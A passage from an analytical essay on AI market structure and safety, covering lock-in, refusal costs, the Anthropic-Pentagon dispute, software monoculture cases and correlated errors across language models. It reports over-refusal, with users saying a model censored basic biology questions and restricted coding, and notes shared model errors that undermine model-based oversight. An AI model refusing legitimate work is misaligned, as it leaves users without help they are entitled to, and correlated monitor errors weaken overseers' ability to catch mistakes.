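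where κ is how much of the harm the deployer bears. Higher switching costs make evidence less useful to the deployer, so it monitors less.

The provider anticipates this. It raises auditability to the procurement floor and no further, because extra auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely. It chooses mitigation according to

e = (λF/k) × [p + (1 − p) × βm/(1 + βm) + Δ]

up to a maximum of θ, at which harm is impossible. Here λF is the size of the penalty, k sets how quickly mitigation becomes expensive, and Δ is the strength of independent audits. The first term in the brackets, p, reflects the fact that less harm means fewer penalties. The second comes from the deployer's reaction. A safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor, which makes evidence of any remaining harm less likely, so the provider gains a little more from mitigation.

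For their worked example, Burnat and Davidson set the starting risk at 0.6, the procurement floor at 0.2 and the other constants at 1.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

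Reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers expected harm by about 27%. Reducing it to zero in the same equations would lower expected harm only to about 0.21, a third of the starting risk. The zero in the last row is due to the audit alone, because in this example an audit strength of 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size.

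In this model of lock-in, no customer ever leaves. There is only one provider, and the deployer's decision to adopt depends only on the procurement floor. A provider that meets the floor keeps the sale however little mitigation it does, even though the deployer can see how much it does. Switching costs matter only because they change how much the deployer monitors, and monitoring affects the provider only through the regulator's penalties. If the penalty is zero, the provider does no mitigation, whatever the switching cost.

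A second provider could change the results in either direction. It might win customers by being safer, which would give both providers a reason to do more about safety, or by being cheaper and more permissive. The model also leaves out reputation because it has only one round, but a provider with a bad record might lose future customers who aren't under contract.

Omitting third parties probably makes easier switching look more effective than it would be. In the worked example, the deployer bears the whole harm (κ = 1). The monitoring equation multiplies κ by effective recourse, so a deployer that bears only a fifth of the harm at a switching cost of 1 behaves like one that bears all of it at a switching cost of 9. Expected harm then returns to 0.37, and the benefit of easier switching disappears. The model also omits victims outside the contract, who might produce their own evidence by complaining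 to a regulator or a newspaper.

### Competition in other markets

Studies of older markets suggest that the effect of competition on safety depends on what customers want. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined how quickly software companies fixed security flaws, which can affect products from several companies at once. Companies released patches sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also released them sooner when the flaw affected companies in other markets, perhaps because the first patch shows attackers where to look in the other products.

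In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that the threat of losing customers made vehicle emissions testing more lenient. They analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Customer pressure favoured leniency because drivers wanted to pass and most of the harm from dirty exhaust fell on other people.

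The conditions for market discipline would predict this difference. An attack on vulnerable software would hurt the people who run it, among others, and once a flaw is public they can see who has fixed it. Drivers could also judge what they were buying, but they wanted leniency. AI providers sell to both kinds of customer, sometimes in the same product. The retailer wants its agent to keep addresses private, as a software user wants a patch. A user who asks the agent for something it should refuse is more like a driver who wants leniency.

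### What refusals cost

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal ends the conversation. A model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment, comparing how often users in two public collections of chat logs sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request.

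The adjustment matters because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue, however the model responds. For the model Koala-13b, the adjustment reduced the gap from 21 percentage points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates of how a refusal affects the share of users who continue, some of them for the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal reduced that share by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The reduction was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, and fell to 13.4 and 9.8 points for the next two versions in the study. For GPT-4o it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

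These chat logs come from older models, and many of the users were enthusiasts and testers, so the figures are weak evidence of how much business providers lose to refusals today. They also measure whether a person sends another message in the same conversation, not whether they cancel a subscription. Continuing doesn't show that a user is satisfied, since in one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

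Still, the results give providers a commercial reason to refuse less. Whether that makes a model less safe depends on which requests it stops refusing. A provider that stops refusing harmless requests can please its users without harming anyone else. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a case from July 2026, when Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 with additional safeguards that it had agreed with the US government. Users complained that the model now censored basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Anthropic said it would try to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. A more accurate filter might satisfy both the users and the government, which had asked for more safety, but loosening the existing filter is quicker than building a better one.

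### When the Pentagon left Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, a very large buyer, left Anthropic over its use restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI made a deal that in effect replaced Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings.

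In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By April, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere. The Pentagon had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

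The Pentagon met most of the conditions for market discipline. It knew exactly what the restrictions were, it had another provider ready, and its departure was expensive for Anthropic. But it used this leverage to demand fewer restrictions. The two sides also disagreed about what was safe. The Pentagon argued that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, and the appeals court's majority took that argument seriously. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Easier switching would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have made it easier for the Pentagon to act on its own view.

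Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the losses, so even a strong threat doesn't always change a provider's behaviour. Ordinary customers have much less power because they can stop buying but can't tell other companies to stop, so the case is a poor guide to how much pressure a bank or retailer could apply.

The government was not entirely free to leave either. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers were defending the blacklisting in court while officials looked for a way to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The Pentagon had found a substitute for Claude in classified work, but the government evidently still wanted something other providers didn't offer. A provider that is hard to replace can more easily keep a safety restriction when a buyer objects to it.

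Consumers reacted in the other direction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. On 28 February, the day after the deal, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their rate in the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by a further 51% the next day, when it became the top app in Apple's American store. This suggests that a refusal can attract users.

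The lasting effect was much smaller than those percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% that Saturday but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had climbed about 100 places in Apple's rankings in the weeks before the final confrontation, so the dispute can't explain its whole rise. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

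Consumers can react quickly because many already have a second app. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of mostly tech-savvy users, found that 170 active users had tried an average of 2.83 AI platforms in six months. Fourteen of the 45 Claude users had switched to it as their main tool, 11 of them from ChatGPT. A person with both apps on their phone can switch in seconds, without rewriting prompts or passing a security review.

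*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge in downloads shows Anthropic's mission and market may be more closely aligned than critics had assumed. Menlo Ventures' figures are consistent with this. They show Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rising between 2025 and 2026, though it might have risen further without the dispute. But consumers were responding to a widely reported public stand on how the military may use AI. They had no comparable way to learn which model was less likely to leak an address, so their response is weak evidence that they would reward a provider for reducing such leaks.

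### Whether easy switching speeds up a race

Easy switching could also make providers rush releases. If deployers move to whichever model is best that month, a provider that delays a release for more testing loses sales in the meantime. It may then test less, either to avoid that loss or because it expects its rivals to test less.

Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this kind of competitive pressure on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real". Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are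 rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI proposes that laboratories agree on the limits and require safeguards before each step up. An AI-assisted summary of the statement, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), adds OpenAI's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said weakened its competitive position.

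Both companies have an interest in describing their own restraint as a sacrifice and in seeing rivals accept the same limits. Their statements are better evidence that they feel competitive pressure than that the pressure comes from customers, since investors, recruits and governments also care who is ahead. Anthropic's delay doesn't show how customers would react either, because they could keep using its existing models in the meantime.

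It is also unclear whether lock-in would slow the race. Suppose a provider earns $1 million a week from deployers that always use the best model available. If it delays a new model by six weeks and they all use a rival's until it arrives, the provider loses $6 million. With high switching costs, most of them would stay during the delay, but new customers who signed with the rival in those six weeks might remain there for years. Higher switching costs also make it more valuable to arrive first, because a locked-in customer is worth more to win. Lock-in probably adds most to the race in a young market, where most customers have yet to choose a provider.

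Amodei replies to the race argument that competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces push its rivals to copy it. Most of his evidence concerns employees. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. The threat of leaving may therefore influence providers more when it comes from researchers, who understand the practices and are hard to replace.

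Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, which has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, customers did not fully make up for those losses, at least at the time.

If a limit applied to every major provider, a deployer impatient with one provider's safety checks would find the same checks at the next. Providers could still compete on price and reliability. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a laboratory would pass it. Impatient customers could still switch to any provider that stayed outside the agreement.

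## How shared software turns separate failures into one

Even a careful provider makes mistakes, and the harm from a mistake depends partly on how many customers share the product. Security researchers made this argument about Microsoft long before anyone sold AI agents. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first person in computer security to use the word "monoculture", at a conference in 1997. In 2003, Geer and six colleagues applied the idea to Windows.

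### Windows and the worms

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited figures showing that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker who found a flaw in Windows could use it against nearly any personal computer. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next), had recently attacked millions of Windows machines. Nimda could get in through any of five flaws, and both worms spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses.

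A spare server protects a company against random faults, such as a broken disk, but if both servers run Windows, the same worm can infect both. Geer and colleagues pointed out that protection against the worm requires a server that runs a different operating system. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also blamed lock-in, because Microsoft had tied its Office programs so closely to Windows that customers could hardly give up one without the other. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that rivals would need to build compatible products.

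The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had spoken out against software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, but it said the authors reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

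One reply was that attackers go after whatever is popular. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes a critic, Gartenberg, who recalled that Macintosh users had regular virus trouble in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. He expected attackers to follow users to any system that grew. He may well be right, but if two unrelated systems each had half the market, an attacker would still need two flaws to hit everyone.

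Another reply is that running one operating system costs less, because staff need to know only that system and a single repair, or patch, fixes every machine. Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer struck, but the worm still spread because many users had not installed it. Geer and colleagues noted that Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, that patches often introduced new faults, and that operators of critical systems put them off for that reason. A second operating system would have added to the work, because a company would have had two streams of patches to test.

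Microsoft later found an easier way to add variety, announcing in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that an attack designed for one copy would be less likely to work on another. Customers would get some of the protection of a mixed market while all running the same product. However, scrambling wouldn't help if the fault came from the software's maker.

### One file, 8.5 million computers

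In July 2024 a fault did come from the maker, the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon software watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to its customers' computers several times a day. According to its *Technical Details* (2024), it sent out a faulty rule file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and replaced the file at 05:27.

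The flaw dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule whose definition had 21 inputs, although Falcon's own code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every earlier rule of this type, and every test, accepted any value for the 21st input. The July file contained the first rule that checked it. The program that screens rule files before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to these errors in combination.

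Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty file reached about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut down.

The best measurements come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues report disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems for a project on ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than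 48. The researchers did not confirm the disruptions with hospital staff, so a few may have had other causes. Still, one of their two methods recorded 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

Replacing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because someone had to repair each one directly. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

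Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use that file. Windows computers were also unaffected if they didn't have Falcon, had an older version of it, or were offline during those 78 minutes. This supports Geer and colleagues' main claim that a mixture of systems limits the damage from one fault. A hospital whose main and spare servers both ran Falcon on Windows could have lost both, while a spare running Linux would have kept working.

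Their 50% cap on operating systems would have reduced the damage by putting more critical work on Linux, but it would have given no one a reason to examine Falcon, a security product found on fewer than one Windows computer in 100. Falcon's overall market share was a poor guide to the harm because its customers were so often hospitals, airlines and banks. The same could be true of a model that has a small share of total spending but runs most hospitals' agents.

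CrowdStrike's main change afterwards was to send each new rule to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups if nothing went wrong. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Neither change involved a mixture of systems. If the July file had gone to 1% of the same computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them, not 8.5 million. Staging works well for faults that appear within minutes, but it would not have caught the missing 21st input in February, when the flaw did no visible harm.

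### A shared part that nobody had listed

Unlike CrowdStrike, the developers of Log4j did not know who all their users were. Log4j is a free software library that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In late 2021 it turned out to contain a flaw that could give an attacker broad control of a computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to a convenience feature that a volunteer contributed in 2013. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November, but someone else made it public before a fixed version was ready.

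Nobody had a list of the products that contained the Log4j logging library. A company that bought its payroll system, web shop and stock control from three competing vendors could have had the same flaw in all three. One American cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 people's work for a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for at least a decade.

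As far as the Board could tell, attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The Board also found that many organisations don't record such attacks and that no authoritative source tracks them, so the true level of exploitation could be higher.

The Board credited standard building blocks with making modern computing possible at its present scale. It asked for better inventories of what each product contains and more money for the volunteers who maintain shared code, but it did not recommend that companies use a greater variety of libraries. This position is reasonable. If thousands of companies had each written their own logging library, many would have made mistakes, and outside researchers would have been unlikely to find them. There would have been more flaws in total, but each would have affected fewer organisations.

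AI agents can resemble either case. A provider that hosts a model can replace a faulty version for every customer at once, as CrowdStrike could replace its file, but it can also distribute a new fault just as quickly. Copies of an open-weight model are more like Log4j, because whoever runs each copy has to find and replace it. Either kind of model can be hidden inside other products. A retailer that buys support, pricing and fraud-checking agents from three vendors may be relying on one model without knowing it.

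### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The computers in these cases failed together because they ran the same code. Engineers had long hoped to avoid this through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Airbus had put two separately written programs into the slat and flap controls of its A310. But the benefit depends on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

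Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to calculate 241 results per case and pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on the same million random tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

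Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the tests, and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar sum gives P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. The excess over 126 was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

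Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. All the shared faults that the researchers examined involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers did not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

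The programs were short, students wrote them, and they all solved the same problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicted, but they didn't claim it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five harnesses and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake occurred in exactly the same cases in programs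 written by different agents in different languages.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been 173. Voting did less to correct mistakes that programs shared. Of the 48 programs, 44% failed at least once, as did 32% of the 17,296 possible groups of three.

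### What correlation does to the number of failures

A short calculation shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose n deployers each have a probability p of a serious agent failure on a given day. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if deployer i has a failure and 0 if it doesn't, so that each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). The correlation ρ between two deployers measures how much more often they fail together than independent deployers would:

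ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is np whatever the correlation. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between one deployer and another, each of which equals ρp(1 − p):

variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

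With 1,000 deployers and p = 1%, an average of ten fail per day. If the failures are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every day has between 4 and 16 failures. If ρ = 0.1, the term in square brackets is 100.9, and the standard deviation rises to about 32.

The same term gives the effective number of deployers, meaning how many independent ones would make the daily failure rate vary by as much:

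effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number for the 1,000 deployers is about 10. It would also be about 10 for a million deployers with the same correlation, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. An insurer that covered all 1,000 and treated them as separate risks would badly misjudge how much money to hold in reserve.

The correlation doesn't determine how many deployers fail on a bad day. A standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 could mean that about 109 deployers fail on roughly one day in 11 and none fail on the other days. It could also mean that about nine fail on an ordinary day and all 1,000 fail on roughly one day in 1,000. Both patterns have p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, but society could cope with the first much more easily than the second.

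### Three providers, or a backup

Now suppose only providers can fail, and each has a 1% chance of an outage on any day. The 1,000 deployers could all use one provider, or split equally among three whose outages are independent.

| | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some deployers are down | 1% | 2.97% |
| Chance that at least two-thirds are down | 1% | 0.03% |
| Chance that all are down | 1% | 0.0001% |
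| Average number down | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 57 |

With three providers, the chance that everyone is down at once falls to one in a million (0.01³), or about one day in 2,700 years. But the chance that somebody is down almost triples, to nearly 3% (1 − 0.99³). Each deployer is still down on 1% of days, so splitting deployers among providers doesn't help an individual retailer. It helps people who depend on many deployers, such as patients who can go to another hospital if the nearest one has lost its systems. A company whose workflow needs all three providers would stop on nearly 3% of days.

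An individual deployer benefits only if it can switch to a backup when its main model fails. Rearranging the definition of ρ gives the chance that both fail:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model fails on 1% of tickets and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 0.31%. The backup still removes more than two-thirds of the failures, but it leaves 31 times as many as it would if failures were independent. The retailer with 50,000 tickets a year would have about 154 failures instead of five. Even a correlation of 0.01 would double the number of joint failures, because rare, independent failures so seldom coincide.

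Two models' failures can have a correlation of 0.3 even if the models share no code. Suppose about 3.3% of tickets are hard, and each model independently fails on 31% of the hard tickets and none of the easy ones. Each model then fails on 1% of all tickets, and both fail on 0.31%. The software reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failure this way, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their reasoning to generative models that write and check software. In Ghanem's version, the chance that a flaw gets past both models is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both.

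Ghanem concludes that auditors should measure independence for each pair of models rather than infer it from vendor names. Two companies with no business connection may still have trained their models on much of the same public text. The 1% and 0.3 in these calculations are illustrative, but researchers have since measured how often real models err together.

### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

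So far, sharing has done harm only when something broke. In the hiring model of Kleinberg and Raghavan, a more accurate shared algorithm can leave both firms worse off even when it works as intended, and a worked example shows how. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm, and the two firms each pick one, in random order. A firm's own ranking has the best candidate on top 57% of the time, while the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. (Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for a firm and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm, a pattern known as the Mallows model.)

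The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and end up with 123.6, although they could have had 124.1 if both had relied on their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

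The proof rests on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that hires second then gains from using an independent ranking, which a shared algorithm can't provide. The second condition is that this firm does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately, because the rival is then less likely to take the best one. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose even though both would be better off without it.

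The loss described by the theorem need not be large or common. In the example it is 0.4%, and both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. Firms can also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines firms that waste interviews by pursuing the same applicants, and finds that they do much better if they account for this overlap instead of simply following the shared ranking.

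Two retailers' purchasing agents could lose out in the same way if both want the last cheap shipment of kettles. Support agents face a different objection, that a person wrongly rejected by one shared system will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this objection fails for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can also end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

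But this reply depends on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, varied algorithms would give a person more chances, but they set that case aside because it would mean more jobs overall. Refunds resemble that case, since a shop can grant any number of valid claims. If every shop's agent used a model that mistook a certain kind of honest complaint for fraud, some customers couldn't get their money back anywhere. With different models, they would probably succeed at some shops.

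Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in sharing. When one algorithm makes all the decisions, investigators can more easily find and correct a bias, whereas the results of many algorithms depend on how they interact. They suggest the best arrangement might be a single system that combines several algorithms, although they doubt whether it is practical.

### Where models differ from other software

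Software faults are usually more uniform than model mistakes. The faulty CrowdStrike file could crash any computer that loaded it into a recent version of Falcon. Agents on the same model don't always make mistakes together, so the correlation between their errors is probably below 1 and will vary with the task.

Model mistakes are also harder to notice and repair. Staff can see at once that a computer has crashed, which is why CrowdStrike could withdraw the file in 78 minutes. A model that misreads guarantee dates may refuse valid refunds for weeks before anyone compares enough tickets to notice. Even then, the provider can't just add a missing input, like the 21st in CrowdStrike's case. It can retrain the model or filter its replies, but either may change answers that were right.

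Most mistakes that agents share have a common cause, like the failures of the computers that received the CrowdStrike file. If two retailers' agents misread the same kind of date, neither has infected the other, whereas the Slammer worm moved from one computer to the next. A fault can still spread when one agent acts on another's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats common causes and spread as separate dangers for a company that runs several agents. It reserves the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that share a vulnerability to the same inputs.

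Changing supplier gives less protection with models than it did with operating systems. Linux computers were unaffected in July 2024 because they didn't use the faulty file, but rival models may still fail on the same tickets. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs are a closer comparison than Windows, because the programmers shared no code and still made the same mistakes.

Variety has become much cheaper, however. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. For decades, this expense largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. Language models have now cut it sharply, as the 69 attempts by coding agents illustrate. A deployer can also use a second model through a gateway without buying new computers, although it still has to adapt and test its prompts. The retailer can therefore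 afford more variety than a company could in 2003, but each extra model will probably protect it less against shared mistakes than a Linux server protected that company against a Windows worm.

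## How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often one model repeats another's mistakes by giving hundreds of models the same questions and comparing their errors. They generally find more shared mistakes than independent models would make. How many more depends on what they count as a shared mistake and how many they would expect by chance.

### Counting shared mistakes

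Suppose the retailer gives two models the same 100 multiple-choice questions about its returns policy, with four options each. Both models score 80, and their answers overlap as follows:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only the first model wrong | 10 |
| Only the second model wrong | 10 |
| Both wrong, same option | 6 |
| Both wrong, different options | 4 |

If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 questions (20% of 20%), but both are wrong on 10. The correlation between their errors, as defined for deployers in the previous section, is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38.

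This count does not depend on which wrong option each model chose. On the ten questions that both models missed, they chose the same wrong option six times (60%). Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Identical wrong answers are a particular problem for anyone who compares two models to catch errors, because the models don't disagree.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. It expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

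κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The retailer's two models chose the same option on 76 questions. Independent models with the same accuracies would both have been right on 64% of questions and would have chosen the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so κ is about 0.31. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option. A model that puts 51% on one option and 49% on another hardly differs from a model with those figures reversed, even though their top answers disagree.

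CAPA still treats all wrong options as equally attractive, while people who write test questions often include one that looks right. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for tempting options by checking how often other models fall for the same one. They consider only the questions that at least one model in the pair got wrong, and calculate the share on which both chose the same wrong option. In the example this is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The share expected by chance is

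expected share = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and h is how often two other models that are both wrong choose the same option. If h is one-third, the expected share is 3.7%, and the formula for κ gives 0.17. If the questions contain such tempting options that h is 60%, the expected share is 6.7% and κ is 0.14. Tempting options then explain why the two models chose the same wrong answers, but not why they were wrong on so many of the same questions.

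### Results from the leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models using their answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. The Stanford leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models, mostly open-weight, to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options.

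When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the chance rate. On HELM, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

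Kim and colleagues then estimated how features of a pair of models related to the pair's agreement on wrong answers. Having the same developer was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on HELM and 6.6 points more on Hugging Face, where having the same base architecture was associated with a further 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered much more than the developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average models. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points. A deployer that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore end up with more shared errors than one that picks two average models from the same company.

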